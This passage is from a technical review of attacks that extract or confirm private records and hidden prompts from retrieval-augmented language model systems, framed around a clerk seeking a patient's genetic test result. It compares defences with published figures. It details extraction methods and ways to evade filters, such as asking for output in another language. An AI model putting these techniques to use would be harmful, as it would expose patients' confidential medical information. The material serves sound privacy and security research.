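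Suppose the clerk sets seven questions of each kind about Ines Vale's letter. Taking the kinds in the order of the formula, a system that has the letter might answer six, seven, five and seven correctly, for a score of 87. A system without it might answer none, two, one and four correctly, for a score of 20. The default threshold is 62.2, so both verdicts are clear.

E-MIA's AUCs ranged from 0.982 to 1.000. At an FPR of 0.5%, it identified 82% to 99.8% of members, compared with 29% to 46% for S²MIA. These results are strong, but all the documents were scientific or medical texts, which are full of precise facts. A short referral letter may not contain enough details for 28 good questions.

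### Watching a completion grow

The third approach still uses the completion but changes what the attacker measures. *BudgetLeak* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from S²MIA, varies the maximum length of the reply. The attacker sends the same query 14 times, with limits from 10 to 270 tokens, and scores each reply against the known text. If the record is in the context, accuracy rises quickly with reply length because the model has more of the real text to use. Otherwise, the extra words are mostly guesses and the score rises more slowly.

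In one version of the attack, the attacker builds a copy of the target system from similar data and uses it to train a classifier on these curves. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on a collection of conversations between patients and doctors, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 76.1% for the best earlier attack. A second version sorts the curves into two groups and needs no training data. Its AUC was 0.978 on the same system, but it was less consistent elsewhere. On one combination of model and dataset, its AUC fell to 0.689, below the Interrogation Attack's 0.733.

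Their test on news articles is the most relevant to the clerk, because the query was the first ten tokens of an article and a request to complete it. This is a repeat attack with retrieval, measured at many lengths. The version without training data had an AUC of 0.978 on Llama 3 and 0.905 on Mistral, compared with 0.612 and 0.691 for S²MIA, which scores a single completion. A repeat attack that looks weak may therefore be extracting useful text that is scored poorly.

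The choice of score made a large difference here too. On the medical conversations, a curve of cosine similarities gave an AUC of 0.794, while a curve based on the number of edits between the two texts gave 0.985.

Making fewer requests weakens the attack mainly when false positives must be rare. On a dataset of web searches, using three length limits instead of all 14 barely lowered the AUC (from 0.980 to 0.974), but it cut the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 11.5% to 1.3%. These percentages are uncertain because the test had 1,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to only one false positive.

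The attacker also has to control the length limit. Developers who reach a model through a programming interface can often set it, as can users of the service in Kulkarni and colleagues' study, but someone typing into a web page usually can't. Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't count BudgetLeak as a purely black-box attack. The clerk could ask for replies of different lengths, but the model may compress its answer to fit, whereas a hard limit would cut it off partway through.

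The table compares the three approaches with S²MIA, using each team's own tests. The figures in different rows are not comparable with each other.

| Attack | Requests per record | AUC | S²MIA's AUC in the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation Attack | 30 | 0.927–0.995 | 0.680–0.825 |
| E-MIA | 28 | 0.982–1.000 | 0.773–0.859 |
| BudgetLeak (no training data) | 14 | 0.689–0.983 | 0.511–0.691 |

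All three attacks beat scoring a single completion, but they take many more requests than a basic repeat attack, which needs only one message. Completion scoring works best with exact text and a model that copies readily. Kulkarni and colleagues ran Repeat under those conditions, but none of the three teams compared its attack with that version.

The question-based attacks should be more useful to someone who remembers a letter's content but not its wording. "How many times has she fallen?" works as well whether the letter says "four times" or "on four occasions". But the attacker still needs to know that the answer is four. Someone who has only the first page of a letter can ask about the second but can't check the answers.

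## From recognising a record to recovering its unknown part

After testing a patient, the Huntington's clinic writes back to the family doctor and keeps a copy in the archive that its assistant searches. Suppose the insurer's clerk has the first page of the reply about Ines Vale. The page describes her falls and ends just before her genetic test result. The clerk sends the text of the page to the assistant and asks for the rest of the reply.

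The assistant continues: "The genetic test for Huntington's disease was positive. We gave her the result in person today." The second page might contain those words, or the model might have made them up based on how such letters usually read.

### Why a membership test doesn't settle it

In a membership attack, the attacker already has the document. He, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that studied recommender systems) point out in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* that this prior knowledge limits what the attack can reveal about the document.

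The clerk would therefore learn little about the second page from a repeat attack with an AUC of 0.98. That AUC applies to someone who has the whole text to score, and the clerk does not have the second page.

The clerk could write out two versions of the second page, one with a positive result and one with a negative, and run a membership test on each. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) describes an older attack on trained models that fills a gap in a record with every possible value and runs a membership test on each version. The clerk needs only two versions because the result has two likely values, but a date of birth in the past century would need about 36,500. The two versions of the letter are also almost identical. Membership tests become much weaker when members and non-members resemble each other, as they did with old and new versions of the same Wikipedia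 summaries.

That study also compared several attacks with always guessing the most common value, and in many cases the attacks did worse. If 80% of the clinic's replies report a positive result, someone who has never used the assistant can guess "positive" and be right 80% of the time. An attack on the assistant reveals something about test results only if it is right more often than that.

### A close match with the wrong diagnosis

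Suppose the real second page begins, "The genetic test for Huntington's disease was negative. We gave her the result in person today." The completion has "positive" instead of "negative" but matches the other 15 of the 16 words, so its ROUGE-L recall is 15/16, or 0.94. Changing that word takes four character edits in a text of 95 characters, an edit distance of 4%.

This completion would count as a success under the criteria used in published studies. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) accept an approximate match when the ROUGE-L recall is at least 90%. He et al. accept an edit distance of up to 10%. Both rules make sense for measuring how much text escapes, because a model may change capitals or spacing while copying the content. But here the error they allow has led the clerk to believe that a woman without Huntington's disease has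 it.

Comparing embeddings doesn't solve the problem, because statements with opposite meanings can have a high cosine similarity. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe".

*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) shows that average overlap can be well above the rate of full recovery. The attack targeted synthetic patient records that a model had learned in fine-tuning, and the attacker might know a patient's name, birth date or visit date. Its average ROUGE-L recall was 0.457, but it recovered only 21% of the records in full. The records were in the model's weights, so these figures don't apply to records in a prompt.

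Some recent tests score the sensitive detail separately. *LatentDx* (2026), a study of AI agents that share rare-disease cases between hospitals, reports how often an attacker recovers the disease as well as the usual similarity scores. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) describes a stricter test, with 1,237 questions about 466 cases. Each question blanks out one sensitive value and offers four candidates of the same kind, such as four names or four sums of money. Recognising the case doesn't help an attacker choose between them, and a random guess is right 25% of the time. The clerk faces the same kind of problem, but with two candidates and a strong prior in favour of one.

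### The formal definition of leakage

Arzanipour and colleagues define leakage for RAG systems. Let D be the database, S ⊆ D its sensitive content and y the system's response. Arzanipour and colleagues say that verbatim leakage occurs if

∃ s ∈ S such that s ⊆ y,

which means that the response contains some piece of sensitive text s. To measure an attack's success, they use a looser condition: the system retrieved some document dᵢ for which sim(y, dᵢ) ≥ τ, where sim is a similarity score and τ a threshold.

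If s is the sentence with Ines Vale's negative result, the assistant hasn't leaked it verbatim, because the response doesn't contain it. But the model may have copied the sentence with the positive result from a reply about another woman. That sentence is also in S, so in that case the response meets the definition. The clinic has then leaked the other woman's diagnosis, and the clerk has attributed it to Ines Vale.

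The looser condition can also count an attack as a success when the clerk has learned something false. If the system retrieved Ines Vale's own letter and the model changed one word, the similarity would still exceed any ordinary threshold.

Neither condition accounts for what the attacker already knew. If the assistant merely repeats the first page, its response contains sensitive text, but the clerk already had all of it. The size of s also matters. The formula requires all of s to appear, while the explanation beneath it refers to "part of the sensitive content". If a single word such as "negative" could count as s, many harmless medical answers would qualify.

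The definition suits an operator who wants to know whether any private text got out. For reconstruction, a better model is the game in *CLIOPATRA*, by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026). It divides a target record t into a part the attacker knows and a part the attacker doesn't:

t = t_pub ∥ t_priv,

where ∥ means joining the two parts. The attacker receives t_pub and the system's output, names one value for t_priv, and wins only if that value is correct. The clerk who names "positive" loses, however similar the rest of the text is.

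### Agreement between several completions

The clerk can't play that game with a referee, but can look for signs that a completion is genuine, such as repeated attempts producing the same text.

Zhang and colleagues asked models directly for their hidden prompts, then used agreement between the replies to judge whether the extracted text was right. They sent up to 105 differently worded requests for each prompt. A small model, trained on 16,000 earlier extractions, estimated how much of the hidden prompt each reply contained by comparing it with the other replies. For most of the models whose results they plotted, more than 90% of the guesses that the method rated as successful were right on every dataset. For Alpaca-7B, the weakest case, the figure was 80%.

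Agreement between completions is good evidence for a long passage, because hundred-word passages invented separately would hardly ever match, but it is poor evidence for a single word. If the assistant doesn't have Ines Vale's letter and writes "positive" 80% of the time because most of the clinic's replies do, it will write "positive" in at least eight of ten completions about 68% of the time. Agreement suggests that the completions have a common source, but that source could be other patients' letters or the model's training.

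The clerk also has to vary the request. Under greedy decoding, the same request always gets the same answer, so sending it ten times gives no more evidence than sending it once.

### Comparison with a model that lacks the database

Chen and colleagues tried to identify which sentences in an answer came from a private database. Their attacker sends the same question to the RAG system and to an ordinary language model. The method splits both answers into sentences and finds, for each sentence Rᵢ from the RAG system, the closest sentence Aⱼ from the ordinary model:

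Sᵢ = maxⱼ cosine(Rᵢ, Aⱼ).

A low score suggests that the sentence contains something the ordinary model doesn't know. To handle pairs like "safe" and "unsafe", the method also tests entailment. It lowers Sᵢ if the two sentences contradict each other and raises it if Aⱼ implies Rᵢ. A small neural network then uses the adjusted score to classify the sentence as private or not.

The researchers tested the method on medical conversations, company emails and a mixed collection of questions and answers, using 30 queries per database. The table shows what share of the private sentences in the answers the method identified.

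| Database | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 93.3% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Company emails | 91.7% | 93.8% | 90.9% |
| Mixed subjects | 83.3% | 81.3% | 76.7% |

The figures that Chen and colleagues call extraction rates measure how well the method sorted sentences the system had already revealed, not how much of the database the attacker obtained. The test was also small, using only the 30% of data held back from each set of queries. To train the classifier, the researchers labelled sentences by checking them against the retrieved documents, which an outsider can't see. A real attacker would probably have to build a similar RAG system to get training data.

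The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which model the target uses. On the medical conversations with a LLaMA2-7B target, the method still identified 87% of private sentences when the comparison model was Qwen2, and 89% when it was GPT-4o.

A large difference between the two answers would suggest to the clerk that the assistant had drawn on the clinic's archive, but it wouldn't show whose letter the assistant had used. A positive result copied from another patient's letter would look just as private as Ines Vale's real result.

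A comparison in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* by Furukawa and Oprea (2026) comes closer to that problem. They note that common dates and places can outrank a person's true details only because the model gives them high probability in general. Their method, COVA, therefore compares each candidate's probability after a prefix about the target with its probability after a generic prefix that mentions nobody.

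Suppose the clerk sends each kind of prefix 100 times and counts the results. These numbers are invented.

| Completion | Generic prefix | Ines Vale's first page | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| "negative" | 15 | 36 | 2.4 |
| Other | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

"Positive" is still the most frequent answer, but her details raise the likelihood of "negative", which suggests that her true result is negative. Furukawa and Oprea studied fine-tuned models and assumed that the attacker could see token probabilities, so counting completions is only a rough substitute. They also found that knowing a little about the target's circumstances can substantially raise an attacker's success, even without the exact wording of the record.

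### Details the attacker can check

The clerk could also send only the first half of the page and see whether the assistant supplies the second half. This is an ordinary repeat attack on the known text, and a match would mean that the letter, or a close copy, is almost certainly in the context.

Details that the clerk can confirm make the rest of the completion more believable, but they don't confirm every word. The risk of switching to another patient's letter is greatest at phrases that many letters share. If every reply in the archive says "The genetic test for Huntington's disease was", a model that has been copying Ines Vale's letter may switch at that phrase and give another patient's result. A correct detail after the result, such as an appointment date the clerk can confirm, would be more reassuring than another one before it.

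Annamalai and colleagues show how effectively an attacker can use known details about a person to recover an unknown one. They attacked a local copy of Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping similar chats and summarizing each group. The attacker knew a user's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wanted to learn the user's disease. By planting chats, the attacker could get the system to reveal details of the user's chat in a summary. In the basic attack, the attacker read the disease from a summary only if it matched enough of the known details, and otherwise guessed.

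When the attacker knew just one symptom, the attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, with nearly 100% precision. The medical chats were synthetic, mixed with real chats on other subjects. The attacker also had a list of possible diseases and, unlike the clerk, could add text to the system's input. But the same check applies in the clerk's case, because a diagnosis is more credible when it appears beside details that fit only one person.

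He and colleagues are less worried about invented text. They argue that current models rarely make up documents when asked to reproduce what they retrieved, and tend to ask for more input if retrieval fails. In their tests, models without a database yielded none of the target documents. They suggest membership tests as a further check. Their argument is reasonable for requests to copy text, but a repeat attack asks the model to continue a text, which it can do fluently with nothing to copy.

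### How much text attacks recover from RAG databases

In most extraction research, the attacker knows none of the records and tries to collect as many as possible, rather than to find one patient's second page.

The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (He and colleagues, 2026) traces the development of these attacks. Zeng and colleagues used random passages from the web to make the system retrieve documents, and added an instruction to reveal them. RAG-Thief, by Jiang and colleagues, uses leaked text to write the next query. The survey also describes *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, in which researchers obtained private content from 25 customised GPTs with at most two queries each. Another attack it describes, by Cohen and colleagues, adds a fixed role-play scenario.

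He and colleagues compared these attacks with their own, SECRET, which automatically searches for wording that the target model will follow. It alternates between exploring the database at random and looking for documents similar to those it has already found. In the tests below, the database held 1,000 medical conversations and the system retrieved ten per query, so copying everything would take at least 100 queries. The table shows the share of the database that each attack recovered in about 300 queries when the system had no instruction to protect its documents.

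| Attack | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill the Beans | 11.1% | 5.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 7.6% | 23.5% | 23.1% | 23.6% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| RAG-Thief | 0% | 25.0% | 39.2% | 44.7% |
| SECRET | 36.5% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 48.7% |

After the first 100 queries, SECRET had already recovered between 25.5% and 30.4%. The researchers' figures don't fully support their claim that earlier attacks did poorly on Claude because it refused. Claude never refused RAG-Thief, yet the attack still recovered nothing, so the model must often have answered without copying the documents closely enough. All four models are also well behind current ones.

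The clerk's chance of getting Ines Vale's second page may differ from the 48% rate, because these attacks spend many of their queries finding documents, whereas the clerk's first page is already a good search key. The clerk depends mainly on the other part of the attack, getting the model to reproduce what the system retrieved.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) measured the two halves separately in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. They ran six attacks on four datasets. Their retrieval score was the number of different target documents retrieved divided by the total number retrieved, so an attack that kept fetching the same documents scored badly. Average scores ranged from 11.7% to 60.9%. The best attack worked well only when the attacker had the same embedding model as the target.

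In the second half, explicit requests for a copy extracted much more of the retrieved text than IKEA, an attack that uses ordinary-looking questions and usually gets paraphrases. Cutting the database's documents into fixed-length pieces reduced extraction, while storing them as short statements of fact exposed more private information per token. A clinic that converts its letters into entries such as "Ines Vale – test result – negative" would make the one detail the clerk wants much easier to extract.

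### Asking the model to reproduce its context

An attacker can also skip the prefix and ask the model to reproduce its hidden text. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 11 models with three collections of prompts. On average, they recovered at least 90% of the tokens in 68% of prompts given to Alpaca-7B, the least vulnerable model, and in 86% of those given to GPT-4.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) refined the request in *RepeatLeakage*. With one attempt at each of 90 hidden prompts, they obtained almost complete copies of 69% from Llama 3, 78% from Phi-3 and 72% from Qwen2. They argue that such copies are trustworthy because a model repeats text from its context instead of relying on what it learned in training. To test this, they corrupted nouns in short factual sentences. Llama 3's average probability for the right answer to a factual question fell from 0.92 to 0.40, while its probability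 for the first token of a sentence it had to repeat fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. But they scored only that first token and corrupted only later ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model would copy the rest faithfully.

A direct request requires no knowledge of any record but is easier to notice than a repeat attack. In tests by Qi and colleagues, a filter for attempts to extract text blocked most attacks that used an explicit request but failed against IKEA's ordinary-looking questions.

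An attacker can also combine the two methods. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a typical leakage attack as a query with one part that steers retrieval and another that asks for the retrieved text. The clerk's first page could steer retrieval. The model would then be less likely to invent an ending, but the clerk would still have to check that the copied letter was about Ines Vale.

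## Defences without a formal guarantee

To defend its assistant, the clinic can check the clerk's message, change what the archive search returns, add instructions to the hidden prompt, edit the reply, or combine replies from several prompts. Few researchers have tested these measures against repeat attacks, so much of the evidence comes from related attacks.

### Checking the message

A repeat attack usually starts with an unfinished text, so the clinic could refuse texts that look cut off. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest having a second language model check the last sentence for missing punctuation, an unclosed bracket or other signs that the text stops early. "Retired piano tuner" would fail that check. They also suggest answering each request twice, once with the private examples and once without. If the model gives a detailed answer only when it has the examples, the details probably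 came from one of them.

They didn't measure either check. The clerk could pass the first by ending the prefix at a full stop, which in a long letter still leaves plenty of text to test. The first check might also block a care home that pasted in one page of a two-page letter. The second check suits the clinic better, because a summary should contain only what is in the submitted letter, but it doubles the number of model calls.

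Another option is to filter suspicious messages. Naseh and colleagues tested Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, and GPT-4o, which they had shown examples of natural and probing queries. GPT-4o flagged every query that directly asked whether a text was in the context, while Lakera flagged 16%. For S²MIA, the attack in their tests that most resembles Repeat, GPT-4o flagged 62.6% of queries and Lakera 7%. The filters may have detected S²MIA by the fixed formatting instructions it puts around the known text, and a bare prefix has no such instructions.

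Stricter filters can flag so many harmless prompts that they are unusable. DataSentinel is a detector for attempts to override a model's instructions. When He and colleagues tested it against their SECRET extraction attack, it caught the attack prompts written for two of the four models and missed those for the other two. It also flagged 96.1% of a collection of complex but harmless prompts.

### Changing what the search returns

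Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, look for queries that are too similar to a single document. Their method, Mirabel, compares the query with every document in the archive. For an ordinary query, the similarities roughly follow a bell curve. For an attack on a document in the archive, one similarity lies far above the rest. Mirabel flags the query if the highest similarity exceeds

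τ = μ + σ × (√(2 ln n) + c / √(2 ln n)), where c = −ln(−ln(1 − ρ)).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the similarities except the highest, n is the number of documents, and ρ is the share of ordinary queries the operator is willing to flag by mistake. The first term in the brackets estimates how far above the mean the highest of n ordinary values should lie, and the second adds a safety margin. With 5,000 letters and ρ at 5%, τ is about 4.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean similarity were 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.05, Mirabel would flag any query whose highest similarity was above 0.64.

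The system then drops the matching document and answers from the others, so the clerk gets an ordinary reply instead of a refusal that would reveal the document's presence. Across three document collections, Mirabel cut the average accuracy of S²MIA from 64.4% to 51.7%. It cut the average accuracy of the Interrogation Attack, which asks yes-or-no questions about a document, from 84.6% to 53.4%. With five documents per query, the share of correct answers for honest users fell only slightly, from 27.2% to 25.3% on Natural Questions and from 73.0% to 70.0% on TriviaQA.

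Those users were asking general questions that several Wikipedia passages could help answer. If a doctor asked a legitimate question about one patient's letter, Mirabel might hide the only document with the answer. The method also removes only one document, so a second copy of Ines Vale's letter would stay in the search results. Each S²MIA query contained half a document. A prefix of a few words might retrieve the letter without being similar enough to reach the threshold, but Choi and colleagues did not test this.

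He and colleagues tested the opposite threshold, which returns only documents that are close enough to the query. At a setting that removed about half of the relevant documents, SECRET still recovered 24.6% of the database in its first 100 queries. Without the threshold, it recovered 25.5% to 30.4%, depending on the model. This defence is even less suited to a repeat attack, because the clerk's query comes from the target letter and is likely to be close to it. At most, the threshold would force the clerk to send a longer prefix.

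The clinic could also have a model paraphrase each query before the search. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing hardly affected retrieval, and S²MIA's queries still retrieved the target document 94.5% to 99.9% of the time.

Paraphrasing should weaken a repeat attack more, because copying depends on matching tokens. But the clerk would still have the exact letter to score against, which the attacker in Kulkarni and colleagues' tests with paraphrased text did not. Paraphrasing could also change a dose or a date in a letter that an honest user wants summarized.

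### Rewording the retrieved documents

The clinic could reword the documents, rather than the query, before the model reads them. He et al. tested this with SECRET on medical conversations. To measure how rewording affected quality, they had GPT-5.4 compare ordinary answers with and without it, where a score of 50% means no loss.

| Treatment of retrieved documents | Database recovered in first 100 queries | Similarity of extracted text to original | Answers preferred over untreated version |
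|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 1.000 | 50.0% |
| Rephrased | 21.6% | 0.974 | 37.1% |
| Summarized | 0% | 0.911 | 19.6% |

Summarizing stopped word-for-word extraction, but most of the meaning still leaked and the answers became much worse. Similarity scores from different encoders aren't directly comparable, but this leakage suggests that rewording the archive might not bring a member's score in a repeat attack below the usual threshold of 0.8 to 0.9.

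Gao and colleagues went further and had GPT-3.5 reduce each retrieved document to short statements that link two things, such as a patient and a symptom. This brought their own attack, DCMI, and the direct question down to an AUC of about 0.5. The defence should also disrupt a repeat attack, since the letter's sentences would no longer be in the context. But Qi and colleagues found that short statements of fact can make private details easier to extract, so the defence may be better at hiding whether a letter is in the database than at hiding a test result in it.

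### Instructions in the hidden prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model to keep its examples private. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write such an instruction, which they put at the end of the prompt. The instruction was to answer without mentioning or hinting at any examples the model had seen.

The instruction weakened Inquiry, the direct question, on TREC but not consistently on the other datasets. Brainwash became slightly weaker in most cases, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this weakening mainly to the extra distance the instruction put between the demonstration and the query. In some cases, Repeat worked better with the instruction than without it.

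They don't explain that last result. Some of it may be chance. The model may also have treated the request as outside the instruction's scope, since finishing a sentence doesn't look like discussing an example. Wording alone may not solve the problem. He and colleagues tried four instructions against SECRET, and extraction changed by between −0.1 and +2.7 percentage points. SECRET can adapt its requests to the instruction, which a clerk with one fixed prefix would not do.

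Jawad and Brunel search for a good instruction automatically. Their method, PSM, adds a short protective text, called a shield, after the operator's prompt. A language model proposes five shields per round for up to ten rounds, and each round builds on the best so far. To score a shield, the researchers send 50 requests for the hidden prompt and compute

L = (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Rₐ),

where Rₐ is the ROUGE-L recall for request a, or roughly the share of the prompt's words that the reply reproduces in order. With β set to 10, the largest Rₐ has the most influence. A shield also receives a heavy penalty if it makes ordinary answers much worse.

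In later tests, the researchers used requests that were not part of the search. The table gives the share of attempts that revealed the meaning of the whole prompt, as judged by another language model. The prompts were like those in customer-service and education products.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | PSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
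| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

For the same kind of prompt, the similarity of ordinary answers to GPT-4o's reference answers was 99.7% to 101.9% of its original level. This measure compares embeddings, so it may not detect a summary that gives the wrong number of falls.

PSM is a clear improvement on a hand-written instruction, but these tests count an attack as successful only if it reveals the whole prompt, and the clerk needs just one letter. If the clinic's four letters were of equal length and made up nearly all of its prompt, a perfect copy of one would give a recall of only about 0.25. The rule for ending the search is also lenient. Under the paper's example threshold, L < 0.65, a shield can pass even if one of the 50 requests recovers 64% of the prompt, as long as the others recover nothing. The clinic could use PSM with its own measure of leakage, such as the highest recall for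 any single letter, and include unfinished letters among the test requests. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Limiting, blocking and rewriting replies

A limit on reply length gives the clerk less text to compare. Kulkarni and colleagues also recommend stopping users from setting the limit to a single token, because one of their attacks collects many one-word guesses. They didn't measure how either restriction affects Repeat. A low limit might not be enough, since the six words "has fallen four times since March" would be strong evidence, and the clinic's users need summaries of at least a few sentences.

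An overlap filter blocks any reply that copies too much from the prompt. Jawad and Brunel tested one that suppresses replies containing any five consecutive words of the hidden prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the same kind of prompts as before, it reduced successful extraction from 59% to 3%. When the attacker asked for the text in another language, the filter reduced extraction only from 59% to 48%. Filters that compare meaning have a similar weakness. In tests by He and colleagues, simple changes to the output format avoided detection completely, with little loss of extracted text.

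Even a filter that nobody can avoid may fail to hide membership. If Ines Vale's letter is in the prompt, the model copies it and the filter blocks the reply. Otherwise, the model writes something else and the clerk receives it. The clerk can therefore tell from a blocked reply that the letter is there. Such a filter can keep private a second page that the clerk hasn't seen, but it does much less for a patient whose letter the clerk already has. It would also block harmless summaries, because medical letters share many five-word phrases.

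Wen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to reword each reply instead of blocking it. This weakened Repeat on all three datasets. Before the rewording, many members had similarity scores close to 1. Afterwards, their scores were spread over a wider range and overlapped more with those of non-members. Most of the improvement was at low false-positive rates, where an attacker would otherwise be most certain of a match.

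The test used only one scoring method, comparing embeddings, and most of its texts were short. A careful rewrite of a longer letter should keep its facts. If the reply says that Ines Vale "has had four falls since March", the clerk can recognise the letter whatever the similarity score. Rewriting might also do little against an attacker who tests whether the letter entails each sentence of the reply. A rewrite that changed the facts would ruin the summaries for everyone else.

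Rewriting also can't help when a single word reveals membership. The Inquiry attack needs only a "yes" or "no", and Brainwash only a label such as "positive". If the second model preserves the word's meaning, the attack still works, and if it doesn't, honest users get wrong answers. Wen and colleagues therefore regard rewriting as a supplement to other measures. They combined rewriting with an instruction and differentially private demonstrations, which cut the advantage of their hybrid attack from 0.59 to 0.11.

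### Combining answers from several prompts

Kulkarni and colleagues adapted a defence from earlier work on classification, in which no single private record can have much influence on the answer. It works as follows:

1. Retrieve the k × m records closest to the user's text.
2. Divide them among m prompts, with k records in each, and get an answer from every prompt.
3. Find the words that occur most often in the m answers.
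4. Give those words to the model and ask for a final answer based on them.

Ines Vale's letter would be in only one of the prompts. If the clerk sent the letter's opening, one answer might mention four falls since March, but the others would probably contain different details, so the defence would drop hers. It should do less damage when a doctor submits a letter for summary, because all m prompts contain that letter and its main facts should recur in the answers.

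The published test covers the researchers' second attack, not Repeat. The second attack asks a question about a passage while revealing more and more of it. In the test, the attacker had the exact text and used every prefix. The table compares the result for one prompt without the defence with the range of results for two to five prompts.

| Model and dataset | AUC, undefended | AUC, defended | TPR at 1% FPR, undefended | TPR at 1% FPR, defended |
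|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, SQuAD | 0.873 | 0.524–0.570 | 10.0% | 1.6–4.4% |
| Gemma 2B, SQuADShifts | 0.867 | 0.538–0.598 | 10.8% | 2.0–4.0% |
| Gemma 2B, NewsQA | 0.894 | 0.546–0.697 | 24.1% | 8.0–25.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B, SQuAD | 0.875 | 0.504–0.554 | 12.2% | 1.1–2.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, SQuADShifts | 0.869 | 0.546–0.580 | 8.9% | 6.8–13.4% |

The table omits Pythia on NewsQA because the defended figures printed for it are identical to those for SQuADShifts, which suggests a copying error.

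The AUC fell substantially in every row, but the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate did not always fall. For Pythia on SQuADShifts, it rose from 8.9% to 12.0% with three prompts and 13.4% with four, so the defence protected the average record but not the most exposed ones. Some of that rise may be noise, since a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to about ten records in this test. Adding more prompts didn't reliably help. Both measures improved steadily with the number of prompts only for Gemma on NewsQA.

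With m prompts, every request takes m + 1 model calls. Kulkarni and colleagues give no figures for the accuracy of the combined answers. A list of frequent words may be enough for a short answer, but it seems a poor basis for a medical summary, which depends on the order of events and on words such as "not". The protection also depends on each record being unique. If the archive holds two similar letters about Ines Vale, a search for the closest matches will probably find both, and her details may then appear in two of the answers.

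### S²MIA and its three defences

Li and colleagues state in the abstract of their S²MIA paper that the attack can escape three representative defences. The first paraphrases the query so that the retriever misses the original record. The second tells the model to summarize the retrieved text instead of repeating it. The third, re-ranking, changes the order of the retrieved records. The table gives the AUCs they report for the threshold version of the attack (T) and the version with a trained classifier (M). The first row covers all five models they attacked without a defence.

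| Defence | Natural Questions, T | Natural Questions, M | TriviaQA, T | TriviaQA, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874–0.892 | 0.863–0.893 | 0.765–0.885 | 0.794–0.871 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.563 | 0.511 | 0.606 | 0.546 |
| Summarizing instruction | 0.598 | 0.532 | 0.569 | 0.491 |
| Re-ranking | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.587 |

These figures contradict the abstract. Under the first two defences, the AUC is between 0.491 and 0.606, which is close to guessing. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their results section that both defences work. They call the effect of re-ranking marginal, but it lowered the AUC by about 0.17 or more in three of the four columns. S²MIA remained somewhat useful to an attacker after re-ranking, as expected, since the target record was still in the context.

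Paraphrasing doesn't reliably stop this kind of attack. In Naseh and colleagues' system, S²MIA still had an AUC of at least 0.68 when GPT-4o paraphrased every query. Two differences from Li and colleagues' set-up could explain the gap between their results. Naseh and colleagues' attacker sent half a document, which contains many clues for the retriever even after rewording, while Li and colleagues' attacker sent a single question. Li and colleagues also designed their paraphrase to disrupt retrieval, whereas Naseh and colleagues used the kind of rewriting that operators already use to improve searches. A paraphrase that keeps an attacker from retrieving the right record would probably do the same to an honest user, and Li and colleagues didn't measure that effect.

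The summarizing instruction worked much better against S²MIA than Wen and colleagues' instruction did against Repeat. One likely reason is that S²MIA used BLEU, which rewards shared phrases, so a summary lowers the score even if it contains the same facts. An attacker who learned of the instruction could switch to a score based on meaning.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these results depend on the attacks the researchers chose. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, the GPT-4o filter flagged every direct question but only 1.2% of the queries from their Interrogation Attack, which they had designed to look natural. Jawad and Brunel likewise warn that a shield may not work against kinds of attack not used in the search for it.

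Choi and colleagues tried to make their evaluation less dependent on the attacker's choices by reporting the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic as well as accuracy. For a membership score, this statistic is the largest gap between the true- and false-positive rates at any threshold. Mirabel reduced it from 0.710 to 0.118 on average for the Interrogation Attack. The highest value with Mirabel for any of the three document collections was 0.172, so no threshold could have given the attacker a larger advantage in those tests. But this limit applies only to one score calculated from one set of questions. An attacker who knows about Mirabel could ask different questions, make each query less similar to the target, or calculate something else from the same replies.

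## What differential privacy guarantees against the attack

Researchers test most defences against particular attacks, and an attacker who changes method may get around them. Differential privacy limits every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, by requiring the system to behave almost the same way whether or not any one record is included.

### The definition

Let M be the whole system that turns private records and a user's message into a reply. Let D and D′ be two collections that differ in a single record. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible replies,

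P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

For the clinic's prompt, D could be the four letters including Ines Vale's, and D′ the same four with hers replaced by another patient's. S could be all replies that mention four falls since March. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, such a reply is at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely with her letter as without it. The rule also holds with D and D′ swapped, so her letter can't make any reply much less likely either.

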